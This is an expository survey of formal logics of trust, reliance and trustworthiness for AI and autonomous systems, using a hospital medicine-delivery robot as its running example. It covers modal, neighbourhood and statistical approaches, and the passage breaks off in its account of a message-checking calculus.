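# Logics of trust and trustworthiness for autonomous and AI systems

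## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness: the background

A logic of trust is a formal language, with rules of inference, for reasoning about when one agent trusts another and what follows from that trust. Philosophers and computer scientists have built several such logics for people, software agents, robots and AI systems, with quite different definitions of trust. Engineers often instead run a system many times and calculate how strongly the results support a claim about it.

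Both approaches can be applied to the practical question of what grounds a hospital needs to let a delivery robot carry medicines. Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center, in New Hampshire, bought three TUG robots for the job because its new pavilion is a long walk from the pharmacy. Two run on a regular schedule and one takes ad hoc requests. The distance is a reason to want the robots, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital may send a vial of insulin with one. To answer that, it helps to separate what the staff think of the robot, what they do with it, and how well it works.

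*Trust* is an attitude that one agent, the truster, has towards another agent or system, the trustee, about a particular task or statement. *Reliance* is acting in a way that succeeds only if the other system performs, whatever one thinks of that system. *Trustworthiness* is a property of the trustee. A trustee is trustworthy if it does what people expect of it to a stated standard, such as delivering the right drawer to the right hospital ward within half an hour in 95% of runs.

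Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. A nurse whose manager has taken away the human couriers relies on the robot but may not trust it. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt 2018) gives the everyday example of people who accept privacy policies they think unreasonable because the service is too useful to refuse. A pharmacist whose only ward is next door may trust the robot but never use it. Many philosophers count reliance as part of trust and would describe the pharmacist differently, but most logics treat trust as an attitude and so allow this case. A good robot still in its crate is trustworthy even though nobody trusts it or relies on it.

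### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Philosophers commonly describe trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is. In a standard example, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) takes from Annette Baier, Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. They relied on those habits without trusting him to keep them, so if he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

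Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, just as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time. The paper criticises a European Commission expert group whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI". Ryan lists five components of trust: the truster is confident that the trustee will do the task, believes the trustee is competent, is vulnerable to the trustee's actions, could feel betrayed if the trustee fails, and believes the trustee is motivated by goodwill or a moral commitment to the truster. AI can satisfy the first three conditions but not the last two, because a computer that will not start can disappoint its user but not betray them, and AI lacks a suitable motive.

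Ryan's argument depends mainly on the motive condition, which Ryan supports with the example of a sexist employer who treats female staff well only from fear of the law. The staff can predict good treatment, so the employer is reliable, but few would call the employer trustworthy. An account that treats trust as just rational prediction cannot distinguish the two, so Ryan concludes that it describes reliance rather than trust. There is also a practical worry that calling the machine itself trustworthy may make it easier for its makers to disown what it does.

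Ryan confined the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, such as the delivery robot. Language-model agents are a harder case. *Honesty and Its Limits* cites a proposal that treats Anthropic's model Claude as an appropriate object of trust.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the general form of the objection:

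1. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or keeps moral obligations towards the truster.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

According to this argument, the terms "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" don't apply to AI systems at all, so an AI system can't be untrustworthy in the way an ill-willed person is.

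Zanotti and colleagues accept that present systems lack motives, but deny that trust in AI has to be the same thing as trust between people. They think comparing definitions will not settle the matter, because the parties also disagree about which relationships count as trust, and so have no agreed cases to test a definition against. (Ordinary usage is on the permissive side. Viehoff (2023) observes that people talk of trusting Google Maps, or of not trusting a vacuum robot.) Zanotti and colleagues ask instead what the notion is for. In the European guidelines, technical robustness is only one of seven requirements, alongside others such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which can match doctors in testing and still do much worse on dark skin, and nobody may be able to reconstruct how it reached a diagnosis. People want more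 from such software than reliability, so they propose a separate notion of human–AI trust. It shares a core with trust between people: the trustee is reliable, reliability is not enough, and the truster is vulnerable.

This reply answers the charge of nonsense, but it less clearly shows a need for the word "trust". Poor performance on dark skin is a failure of reliability, provided that the standard applies to each skin tone separately. Transparency and oversight are different from reliability, but a list of requirements could include them without being called "trustworthiness".

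Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, add that talk of trust in AI need not be literal. The philosophers Simion and Kelp, whom *Honesty and Its Limits* discusses, instead argue against the claim that machines have no obligations. They hold that an artefact's function brings norms with it, and that an artefact disposed to meet those norms is trustworthy. On this view, a delivery robot ought to reach the ward in roughly the sense that a heart ought to pump.

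Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a measure of how efficient reliance is. Reliance is the basic relation, and no extra factor is needed to turn it into trust. In Ferrario's example, a lung specialist, Bob, uses an AI system to read X-rays. He follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but only after rereading the documentation and interrupting other doctors for second opinions. His colleagues make equally good decisions with far less checking, so they trust the system more. Trust rises as monitoring falls and as the user's confidence in the system grows. On this account, any reliance involves some trust, so the nurse without couriers trusts the robot a little, even if reluctantly.

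This account is attractive because researchers can measure monitoring. But by that measure, a ward that stops checking deliveries because it is short of staff looks the same as one that stops because a year of records showed no errors. Ferrario distinguishes these cases by also requiring that reliance be *calibrated*, meaning that the system's actual trustworthiness causes it.

The dispute makes little difference to most of the logics, because they do not require the trustee to have goodwill. A reader who agrees with Ryan can read "trust" in these logics as "reliance on good grounds" without changing any formulas.

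### Warranted trust, and trust that matches

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues tie all trust in AI to a *contract*, an explicit statement of what the system is to do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep the contract. A person trusts the system if they perceive it as trustworthy to that contract and accept vulnerability to its actions. If the person sees no risk, there is no trust. They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

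Warranted trust depends on how trustworthy the system is, so it should change if the system gets better or worse. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since both cost money, but if someone made the model's predictions worse and left the interface alone, the user would trust it just as much. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment based on this idea, in which researchers measure users' trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

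They distinguish two routes to warranted trust. A user may understand how the system reasons and find that it reasons as it should, or may judge the system by its behaviour, typically in tests. Trust based on behaviour is in effect trust in the evaluation, and it is warranted only to the extent that the test cases match the real ones. A hundred trips through empty corridors at night, for example, are weak evidence of how a robot will behave in busy corridors at noon.

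Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, look at the fit between trust and trustworthiness and leave the cause aside. They work on teams of humans and artificial agents, and define the trust of agent x in agent y as a belief:

T(x, y) = B<sub>x</sub>(TW<sub>y</sub>)

Here TW<sub>y</sub> stands for y's trustworthiness and B<sub>x</sub> for "x believes". Trust is *appropriate* when the belief matches the facts. Over-trust can lead someone to let an incompetent driver take the wheel, and under-trust can lead them to walk when they could have had a safe lift. In the later account, trustworthiness also depends on the truster, since y may be benevolent towards one person and not another.

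Trust can match a system's trustworthiness without being warranted, or be warranted without matching it. If a nurse trusts an excellent robot because of its shiny casing, the trust matches the robot's trustworthiness but has the wrong cause. If another nurse reads the delivery records every month but always draws too optimistic a conclusion, that nurse's trust responds to the robot's performance but is still too high.

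### The tools

**Belief and possible worlds.** The symbol B<sub>x</sub> is a modal operator: placed before a statement, it shows how the statement holds, in this case as something x believes. Logicians usually interpret it with a possible-worlds model, a set of situations with links showing which of them an agent cannot rule out. The agent believes a statement at a world if the statement is true in every world linked to that one. Suppose a nurse is waiting for a dose, and the robot is in fact stuck in a lift:

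| World | Dose arrives? | On time? | Linked, for the nurse, to the actual world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |
| w3 (actual) | no | no | no |

The dose arrives in both linked worlds, w1 and w2, so the nurse believes that it will arrive. This belief is false in w3, which the model allows because w3 has no link to itself. The dose is on time in one linked world and late in the other, so the nurse believes neither that it will be on time nor that it will be late. If "the robot is trustworthy" replaces "the dose arrives", the same pattern of links represents over-trust.

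Operators can also nest, as in "the robot believes that the nurse believes it is trustworthy". To evaluate this sentence, one follows the robot's links and then the nurse's links from each world reached. The model is idealised because its agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which real people do not.

An **inference rule** lets one derive a new statement, the conclusion, from given statements, the premises. For example, one may infer "the drawer is locked" from "if the latch sensor reads *closed*, the drawer is locked" and "the latch sensor reads *closed*". Logics of trust add rules in which a premise or the conclusion is a statement about trust.

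**Probability and frequency.** Suppose the hospital requires the robot to succeed in 95% of runs, and it succeeds in 88 of 100 trial runs. The *expected probability* is 0.95 and the *observed frequency* is 0.88. Calculating a frequency requires both the number of successes and the number of runs. The Robot Report, a trade publication, relays a manufacturer's count of more than 125,000 elevator rides by its hospital robots, but the success rate can't be calculated without also knowing the number of failures.

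A robot with exactly the required 0.95 chance of success would not succeed exactly 95 times in every 100 runs. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the hypothesis being tested were true. If the runs are independent and each has a 0.95 chance of success, the probability of 88 or fewer successes in 100 runs is about 0.004, so the trial is strong evidence against the hypothesis. With 22 successes in 25 runs, the success rate is also 0.88, but the p-value is about 0.13, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Neither p-value is the probability that the robot meets the requirement.

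A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data, whereas a test checks a single value. A 95% confidence interval is computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For 88 successes in 100 trials, a common method (Wilson's) gives roughly 0.80 to 0.93, which excludes the required 0.95. The 95% describes the method, since any particular interval either contains the true value or does not.

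### Describing trust and prescribing it

The formula T(x, y) = B<sub>x</sub>(TW<sub>y</sub>) describes when x trusts y, which is when x believes that y is trustworthy. A nurse who believes this of a system only because it has a shiny casing still satisfies the formula. Castelfranchi and Falcone's better-known definition, which uses beliefs about ability, willingness and goals, is richer but also descriptive. A hospital that asks what it is permitted to do needs a logic that includes a norm, meaning a condition that trust can fail to meet.

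One candidate is Centeio Jorge and colleagues' requirement that the truster's belief match the trustee's actual trustworthiness. This is a reasonable standard for judging trust from outside, but it is almost no help to a truster deciding whether to trust, because anyone who could check the belief against the trustee's actual trustworthiness would already know how trustworthy the trustee is. The causal test for warranted trust is easier to apply, since an experimenter can degrade a system on purpose, but it is also a way of assessing trust that somebody already has.

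The alternative is to permit trust only on evidence of a specified kind. Some logics do this by defining trust through the result of a statistical test. The truster can apply such a rule in advance, but may follow it correctly and still be wrong. For example, a robot with a true success rate of 0.85 will sometimes do well enough in a hundred runs to appear more reliable than it is. A hospital has to decide before the first vial leaves the pharmacy, so it must rely on fallible rules of this kind and decide how often it can tolerate their failure.

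## Trust as a belief about ability, willingness and goals

Many logics of trust start from a theory by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council. In their analysis, agent i trusts agent j to do an act in order to achieve a goal when four conditions hold:

1. i has the goal.
2. i believes that the act, if j does it, would achieve the goal.
3. i believes that j can do the act.
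4. i believes that j will do the act.

A nurse who trusts the delivery robot with a dose of insulin has the goal of getting the insulin to the ward, and believes that a delivery would achieve this and that the robot can and will make it. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the robot's ability its *competence* and its willingness its *disposition*. Because trust consists of a goal and beliefs, the truster needs a mind, but the trustee doesn't. Nygren (2015), in *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments*, gives the example of trusting an alarm clock, whose "willingness" is just the fact that it will ring.

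### Why the relation has four places

The formula T(x, y) from the previous section has places only for a truster and a trustee. Herzig points out in *A minimal logic of trust* that someone may trust a physician to treat their flu but not to repair their car, so the relation also needs a place for the act. Refraining from something also counts as an act. For example, Herzig trusts the French contact-tracing app TousAntiCovid to store his contacts and to refrain from revealing his position to the police, but doesn't trust it to give advice about vaccines.

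The fourth place is for the truster's goal. A porter who expects the robot to pass the pharmacy door at ten, but doesn't care whether it does, is making a forecast, and it would be odd to call that trust. An act can also serve one goal and not another. The nurse may trust the robot to make a delivery when the goal is to get insulin to the ward, but not when the goal is for the patient to get the right dose. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a fifth place for context, because someone may trust a driver in town but not in a war zone. Most formal versions leave it out.

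Economists have often defined trust much more simply, as the probability that the trustee will perform. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that this makes "trust" a redundant word for a calculated risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but argue that a single number leaves out what people need to know. In their example, an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school asks his son what the boy is like, rather than how probable an assault is.

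The separate beliefs also matter for deciding what to do. Suppose a nurse gives the robot a 70% chance of delivering on time. If a slow lift is causing the delays, the hospital should fix the lift, and if the robot keeps losing its way, the hospital should repair the robot. The probability is 70% in both cases, so the hospital can't use it to choose between them. This is a good argument against using a single number, but a weaker one against using probability, since an economist could assign a probability to each component belief. Castelfranchi and Falcone do something close to that when they grade trust by multiplying the truster's degrees of certainty in the component beliefs.

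### Trust here and now, and trust whenever conditions arise

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2010), in *A logic of trust and reputation*, turned the four conditions into a formula. Their logic has modal operators for belief, choice, time and action:

- Bel<sub>i</sub> φ: agent i believes φ.
- Choice<sub>i</sub> φ: i has chosen φ as a goal.
- F φ: φ will be true at some later time.
- After<sub>j:α</sub> φ: φ is true after every possible performance of act α by j.
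- Does<sub>j:α</sub> φ: j is about to do α, and φ will be true afterwards.

They define ability and intention from these. Agent j *intends* α if j has chosen to do α next. Agent j is *capable* of α if it is false that a contradiction holds after every possible performance of α by j. This definition works because if j cannot do α, there are no possible performances, so any statement, even a contradiction, holds after all of them.

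*Occurrent trust*, meaning trust here and now, is then:

OccTrust(i, j, α, φ) = Choice<sub>i</sub> F φ ∧ Bel<sub>i</sub>(Capable<sub>j</sub>(α) ∧ Intends<sub>j</sub>(α) ∧ After<sub>j:α</sub> φ)

Without the capability condition, a truster could count a dismantled robot as certain to succeed in delivering insulin. The robot can make no deliveries, so it is vacuously true that the insulin arrives after every delivery it can make. The trustee must also intend to act now, because a trustee that only had to intend to act eventually could postpone the job forever.

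One of Nygren's axioms guarantees that an agent who is capable of an act and intends it will do it. Anyone who trusts therefore believes that the goal will come true. Trusters are also never mistaken about their own trust, since i trusts j exactly when i believes that i trusts j. This is an idealisation, because people can stop trusting someone long before they notice.

Occurrent trust requires a current goal, which is too narrow for some ordinary cases. In Nygren's example, someone trusts the local bookshop to supply a book that they don't yet want but may need for an essay one day. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues call this *dispositional trust*. Agent i has it towards j, for circumstances k, if:

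- i thinks it possible that, now or later, k will hold and i will have the goal φ; and
- i believes that whenever k holds and i has that goal, j will be capable of α, will intend α, and would achieve φ by doing it.

Dispositional trust provably turns into occurrent trust once i acquires the goal and believes that k holds. Occurrent trust does not imply dispositional trust, because a nurse may trust the robot with today's delivery and have no view about next month's. A hospital choosing which robot to buy needs dispositional trust, while a pharmacist loading a drawer needs occurrent trust.

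An earlier version of the paper, *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, separates the circumstances for ability, effect and intention and illustrates them with a mail-order seller. The seller can send the parcel if they are not ill and have an address for the buyer. Once sent, the parcel will arrive if the address is right and the post is not on strike. The seller will intend to send it if, for example, they believe that the buyer has paid. A buyer who lists these circumstances separately knows what to check before ordering.

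The same paper defines *reputation* by replacing the truster with a group. A robot has a good reputation among the nurses if the nurses, as a group, hold the beliefs that make up dispositional trust and have a matching group goal. A group belief here is one the members publicly accept, even if some of them don't hold it privately. A nurse can therefore know that the robot has a good reputation and still not trust it.

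### The minimal logic, step by step

The 2010 logic has many operators and axioms, which makes automated reasoning hard. An intermediate proposal, *A simple logic of trust based on propositional assignments*, allows only acts that make a statement true or false. Herzig's minimal logic also uses simple acts, and defines them by who controls what and who is trying to change it.

Take two agents in a cold room. Let h stand for "the heating is on" and w for "the window is closed". For each agent i and each such variable p there are two further atoms, or basic statements:

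- c<sub>i</sub>p: agent i controls p.
- t<sub>i</sub>p: agent i is trying to change p.

A state of the room is a list of the true atoms, and any atom missing from the list is false. Suppose the actual state is

V = {c<sub>1</sub>h, t<sub>1</sub>h, t<sub>1</sub>w, c<sub>2</sub>w}.

The heating is off and the window is open, since neither h nor w is on the list. Agent 1 controls the heating and is trying to switch it on. Agent 1 is also trying to close the window, which only agent 2 controls. Agent 2 isn't trying to do anything.

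**The successor state.** Each state has exactly one successor. A variable changes its truth value if some agent controls it and is trying to change it. Agents then stop trying to change any variable that has changed, and everything else stays the same. The successor of V is {h, c<sub>1</sub>h, t<sub>1</sub>w, c<sub>2</sub>w}, so the heating comes on, the window stays open, and agent 1 is still trying to close it. The formula X φ means that φ is true in the successor, so X h and X ¬w are true at V.

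The **historical necessity** formula □ φ means that φ is true whatever the agents attempt. We evaluate it by keeping the facts and control atoms fixed and checking φ under every possible pattern of attempts. Two agents and two variables give four attempt atoms, and so 16 states. X ¬w is true at V, but □ X ¬w is false, because agent 2 could try to close the window and would succeed.

**Acts, ability and effect.** An act consists of some variables to change and some to leave alone. Closing the open window, for example, changes w and has nothing to leave alone. Herzig then defines the parts of trust:

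- Can(j, act): j controls every variable in the act.
- Will(j, act): j is trying to change all the variables that the act changes, and none of those that it leaves alone.
- Causes(j, act, φ): □((Can(j, act) ∧ Will(j, act)) → φ).
- Goal(i, φ): B<sub>i</sub> □(Pref<sub>i</sub> → φ), where Pref<sub>i</sub> is a formula describing the outcomes that i prefers.
- Trust(i, j, act, φ): Goal(i, φ) ∧ B<sub>i</sub> Causes(j, act, φ) ∧ B<sub>i</sub> Can(j, act) ∧ B<sub>i</sub> Will(j, act).

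Does agent 1 trust agent 2 to close the window, so that it is closed in the next state? The goal φ is X w. Suppose agent 1 prefers a warm room, with the heating on and the window closed, so that Pref<sub>1</sub> is X(h ∧ w). The answer also depends on what agent 1 believes. Suppose agent 1 is sure that agent 2 is about to act, and so considers only one state possible:

V′ = {c<sub>1</sub>h, t<sub>1</sub>h, t<sub>1</sub>w, c<sub>2</sub>w, t<sub>2</sub>w}.

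| Condition | Check at V′ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal(1, X w) | Whenever the heating is on and the window closed next, the window is closed next | true |
| Can(2, close) | c<sub>2</sub>w is on the list | true |
| Will(2, close) | t<sub>2</sub>w is on the list | true |
| Causes(2, close, X w) | Agent 2 tries to change w in 8 of the 16 states, and the window closes in all 8 | true |

All four conditions hold, so "agent 1 trusts agent 2 to close the window" is true at the actual state V. But agent 2 isn't trying to close it at V, and the window stays open.

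Herzig proves that every formula without a belief operator is equivalent to an ordinary combination of atoms. Here, Causes(2, close, X w) reduces to "agent 2 does not control the window, or the window is open". Given the goal, agent 1's trust is the belief that the window is open, that agent 2 controls it, and that agent 2 is trying to change it. The window has to be open because attempts in this logic flip a variable, so the same attempt on a closed window would open it.

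Two consequences of the definitions are less welcome. The first is that they rule out trust in a partner who contributes only part of what the goal needs, which is the usual situation in a team. Suppose agent 1's goal is the warm room itself, X(h ∧ w). Agent 1 is about to switch the heating on and believes that agent 2 is about to close the window, so agent 1 expects a warm room. Yet agent 1 doesn't trust agent 2 to close the window for the sake of a warm room, because Causes requires agent 2's action to achieve the goal whatever everyone else attempts, including agent 1, who might have left the heating off.

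The other consequence is that agent 1 can trust agent 2 to leave the window alone only if agent 1 believes that agent 2 could move it, because Can requires control even over the variables that an act leaves alone. By this definition, nobody can trust an app to keep their location private if they believe it has no access to their location. This may be what the word "trust" means, since there is nothing left to trust the app about, but an engineer would usually prefer the app without access.

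### What a computer can decide

A program that reasons about trust has to determine whether a formula is true in at least one state (satisfiability) and whether it is true in a given state (model checking). Herzig reports that both problems are PSPACE-complete for the part of the logic without belief. This means that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that both are as hard as any problem with that property. For example, ten agents and twenty variables give 200 attempt atoms, so the □ operator can range over 2<sup>200</sup> patterns of attempts. A program can examine these patterns one at a time and reuse the same memory, but this can still take an enormous amount of time in the worst case.

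This improves on the standard logic of agency, known as *stit* logic, from "sees to it that". Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin (2022) review the complexity of stit logic in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'*, the source of the minimal logic's notions of control and attempt. Satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete with two or more agents, which computer scientists believe is harder than PSPACE, and undecidable when groups can act. Model checking is hardly feasible because the models are typically infinite. In their own logic, a state is a finite list, like V above.

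The complexity result covers Can, Will and Causes, but trust also involves belief, and Herzig only conjectures that adding belief makes satisfiability no harder. Belief also brings back possible-worlds models, which can be very large. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (2024) describes a way around this by giving each agent a finite *belief base* and computing the links between worlds from it. It extends the method from beliefs to motivational attitudes, both of which a logic of trust needs.

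### Distrust and mistrust

Herzig thinks that European policy on trustworthy AI treats trust as good in itself, although distrust is often the better attitude. So he also defines two negative attitudes. *Mistrust* is meant to be ignorance: the truster has no information about the trustee, usually because they have never dealt with each other, and tends to look for some. *Distrust* is a belief that the trustee will act badly, usually after bad experience, and leads the truster to keep away. The formulas are:

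- Mistrust: Goal(i, φ) ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will)
- Distrust: Goal(i, φ) ∧ B<sub>i</sub>(Causes ∧ Can ∧ ¬Will)

The formulas do not match the descriptions. Here is what they give for agent 1, who wants the window closed, under four different beliefs:

| Agent 1 believes that agent 2 … | Trust | Distrust | Mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| can close the window and is about to | yes | no | no |
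| can close it but won't | no | yes | yes |
| can't close it | no | no | yes |
| can close it, and may or may not try | no | no | yes |

Distrust always implies mistrust in this logic. If agent 1 distrusts agent 2, agent 1 believes that agent 2 will not do the act. Because beliefs are consistent, agent 1 does not also believe that agent 2 will do it, which is enough for mistrust. This conflicts with the intended distinction, in which an agent who distrusts has information and one who mistrusts has none. In effect, the formula for mistrust means "has the goal and does not trust". Software that responded to mistrust by gathering information would keep investigating a supplier that it already distrusted.

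Believing the trustee incompetent does not count as distrust, because the formula requires a belief that the trustee can do the act. Under this formula, a patient who thinks a surgeon well-meaning but incompetent does not distrust the surgeon. This departs from the original theory, in which, according to Nygren, distrust may rest on either inability or unwillingness. Nygren's formula for distrust covers both. But Nygren's formula for *lack of trust*, which is supposed to mean having no opinion either way, has the same form as Herzig's mistrust and therefore the same fault.

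The repair is to define trust, distrust and ignorance in terms of C, the conjunction Causes ∧ Can ∧ Will. An agent with the goal trusts if it believes C, distrusts if it believes ¬C, and is ignorant if it believes neither. Exactly one of these is then true, and agent 1 distrusts agent 2 if it believes that agent 2 can't close the window. The drawback is that a robot with a flat battery falls into the same category as one programmed to steal drugs. Nygren's definition of mistrust could separate them, since it applies when the truster believes that the trustee can bring about the opposite of the goal and is about to do so.

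### Beliefs without evidence

Like the simpler formula T(x, y), these definitions do not specify why the truster holds the beliefs. In the example, agent 1 may have seen agent 2 stand up and reach for the window, or may just be an optimist. In either case, agent 1 considers only V′ possible, so the same formulas are true and agent 1 trusts agent 2. The axioms for belief require consistency and self-knowledge, but they do not require an agent to have grounds for its beliefs.

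Castelfranchi and Falcone drew this distinction in their 2000 paper, calling trust rational when it is based on good evidence and "faith" when it is not. They add that a truster should stop collecting evidence when the next piece is not worth the effort of getting it. But both kinds count as trust in their theory, and both add to the degree of trust. The distinction is part of their advice on how to trust well, not their definition of trust, and the logicians formalised only the definition.

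## Trust in what a source reports

Many of a truster's beliefs come from other agents. A nurse who can't see into a locked drawer may believe that it holds insulin because the pharmacy computer shows that it does. Liau (2003), in *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems*, built a logic for trust of this kind, which concerns a statement rather than an act. It adds two modal operators to the belief operator B<sub>i</sub>:

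- I<sub>ij</sub> A: agent i has received the information A from agent j.
- T<sub>ij</sub> A: agent i trusts j's judgement on the truth of A.

The central principle connects all three:

(B<sub>i</sub> I<sub>ij</sub> A ∧ T<sub>ij</sub> A) → B<sub>i</sub> A

In Liau's logic, if the nurse believes the computer has reported that the drawer holds insulin, and trusts the computer about that, then the nurse believes that the drawer holds insulin. This trust does not require the nurse to have a goal, and unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone, Liau does not define it in terms of simpler attitudes.

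Suppose the nurse has just watched a pharmacist put morphine in the drawer, and so reads the report but doesn't believe it. By the same principle, the nurse doesn't trust the computer on this statement, however good its record. Because beliefs are consistent, a nurse who receives contradictory reports from two computers can't trust both on the matter. "Trust" here means trust after weighing everything else, so the logic can't describe someone who trusts a source but has better evidence against what it reports.

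### Why trust obeys fewer laws than belief

An agent in this logic believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but it may trust a source on some statements without trusting it on everything that follows from them. Trust is guaranteed to extend from one statement to another only when the two are logically equivalent.

A nurse can sensibly trust a porter's report that the robot is in the east lift with its red light on, but not a report only that it is in the east lift, even though the first report implies the second. A porter who mentions the light has probably seen the robot, while one who gives only the location may be guessing from the timetable.

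Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, object that artificial agents are rational and draw the consequences of what they hold. They argue that if an investor trusts an analyst on "this company's finances are excellent" and on "if its finances are excellent, it is worth investing in", the investor should also trust the analyst on "it is worth investing in". But if the analyst reports both premises, the investor believes both and can draw the conclusion unaided. A law that extends trust to the conclusion matters only when the analyst reports the conclusion alone, and the analyst may then have reached it on weaker grounds, such as a tip from a friend.

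Liau therefore can't model trust with links between worlds. If trusting the porter on A meant that A was true in every linked world, each consequence of A would be true in those worlds too. Liau uses a *neighbourhood model* instead, which gives each world a list of sets of worlds for each pair of agents. Agent i trusts j on A if the set of worlds where A is true is on the list. In the porter's case there are four worlds:

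| World | Robot in the east lift? | Red light on? |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

The longer statement is true in {w1} and the shorter one in {w1, w2}. If {w1} is the only set on the list, the nurse trusts the porter on the longer statement but not the shorter one.

In the model, the central principle requires that if a set on the list contains every world that fits what the nurse believes the porter reported, it also contains every world the nurse considers possible. After the longer report, the nurse can therefore consider only w1 possible. After the shorter report, the principle has no effect because {w1} leaves out w2, so the nurse may still consider all four worlds possible.

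### Sincerity, competence and vigilance

Liau's operator doesn't show what the truster thinks is good about the source. The logician Robert Demolombe separated several properties that a source may have, each of them a conditional:

| Property of source j | Condition |
|---|---|
| Sincerity | If j reports A, j believes A |
| Competence | If j believes A, A is true |
| Validity | If j reports A, A is true |
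| Vigilance | If A is true, j believes A |
| Cooperativity | If j believes A, j reports A |
| Completeness | If A is true, j reports A |

Trusting j in one of these respects means being convinced that the conditional holds. *Trust, Belief and Honesty* (Pearce and Uridia, 2015) illustrates the difference with a used appliance at a flea market. A buyer may trust the trader to be sincere in saying that it works, but still reject it after finding signs of damage.

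A source that is both sincere and competent is also valid, and a truster who believes a source is valid will believe its reports, as Liau's principle requires. But a source can be valid when it is neither sincere nor competent. A supplier who lies about a delivery date, and is also wrong about it, may happen to give the right date.

Vigilance and cooperativity together give completeness, which lets a truster draw conclusions when no report arrives. If a nurse trusts the robot to report every fault and receives no report, the nurse can infer that there is no fault. This trust needs separate grounds from trust that the robot's reports are true, because a robot with a flat battery sends no false reports but no true ones either. Liau's central principle covers only reports that the truster receives.

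Liau considers some optional, stronger notions of trust. *Symmetric trust* means that whoever trusts a source on A also trusts it on not-A, which suits someone about to ask a question who doesn't know what the answer will be. It doesn't suit a medical test that rarely gives false positives but often misses the disease, since a doctor should trust its positive results more than its negative ones. *Cautious trust* adds the belief that the source is sincere and competent.

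Pearce and Uridia prove that in Liau's basic logic, i can trust j on A without believing that j believes A. They find this counter-intuitive and propose logics that rule it out. They may be right about people, but Liau's version is better for instruments, since a pharmacist can trust the thermometer in the drug fridge without supposing that it believes anything.

Leturc and Bonnet isolate trust in sincerity. In their logic, if i trusts j's sincerity about A, i believes that j believes A, but i need not believe A. A police officer can therefore trust two witnesses who contradict each other, since one may be honestly mistaken, but can't trust one witness on both A and not-A. In Liau's logic, by contrast, an officer who has heard both witnesses can't trust both, but can trust a single witness's judgement on A and on not-A before hearing which one the witness asserts. Because Leturc and Bonnet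 use ordinary links between possible worlds, every agent in their logic trusts every other agent's sincerity about all logical truths, even if the other agent has never spoken.

### Extending trust by topic

Dastani, Herzig and colleagues (2005), in *Inferring Trust*, observe that Liau's logic explains the consequences of trust but not where it comes from. They add two ways to acquire it, and illustrate them with an agent that needs an interest rate and doesn't know which of three web services to trust:

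1. The agent asks a service for the euro–dollar exchange rate, which it already knows.
2. The service answers correctly, so the agent trusts it on that exchange rate.
3. Exchange rates and interest rates belong to the same topic, financial information, so the agent also trusts the service on interest rates.
4. The service reports an interest rate, and the agent believes it by Liau's principle.

Step 2 gives the agent trust only in a statement that it already believes, so the trust becomes useful only in step 3, which depends on how broadly someone has defined the topics. Dastani and colleagues also assume that the service has nothing to gain from appearing trustworthy. Without this assumption, a dishonest service could answer the easy questions correctly and lie about the important one. They concede that one right answer is not always enough, since a teacher doesn't trust a student on a whole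 exam after the student gets the first question right.

Mixed results cause a worse problem. Under a matching rule, the agent does not trust the service on a statement if the service gets a test question about it wrong. Suppose a service gives the right exchange rate but then answers a test question about an interest rate incorrectly. Extending trust by topic from the first answer implies that the agent trusts the service on that interest rate, but the second answer implies that it doesn't. The rules therefore contradict each other and cannot describe a source that is usually but not always right, as most good sources are.

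Hunter and Booth (2018), in *Trust as a precursor to belief revision*, instead represent each source's expertise as a partition of the possible states, which groups together the states that the source can't tell apart. The truster uses this partition to weaken a report before accepting it. Suppose a porter can see whether the robot is moving but not what it carries. If the porter reports that the robot is moving and carrying insulin, the nurse accepts only that it is moving. In Liau's logic, the nurse can also accept just half of the report, but only if the nurse already trusts the porter on that half as a separate statement.

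### Checking a message before accepting it

Primiero and Raimondi (2014), in *A typed natural deduction calculus to reason about secure trust*, replaced the trust operator on judgements with a procedure for handling messages. Their system, SecureND, consists of inference rules. Each agent has a *profile*, a list of the statements it currently accepts, and trust depends on whether a message fits the profile. In 2020 Primiero, in *A Logic of Negative Trust*, gave a fuller version with these rules, where Γ is the agent's profile, m is a message, and Γ ⊢ X means that X follows from the profile:

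1. **Read.** If the access policy lets the agent see the sender's messages, then Γ ⊢ Read(m).
2. **Trust.** If Γ ⊢ Read(m), and Γ stays consistent when m is added, then Γ ⊢ Trust(m).
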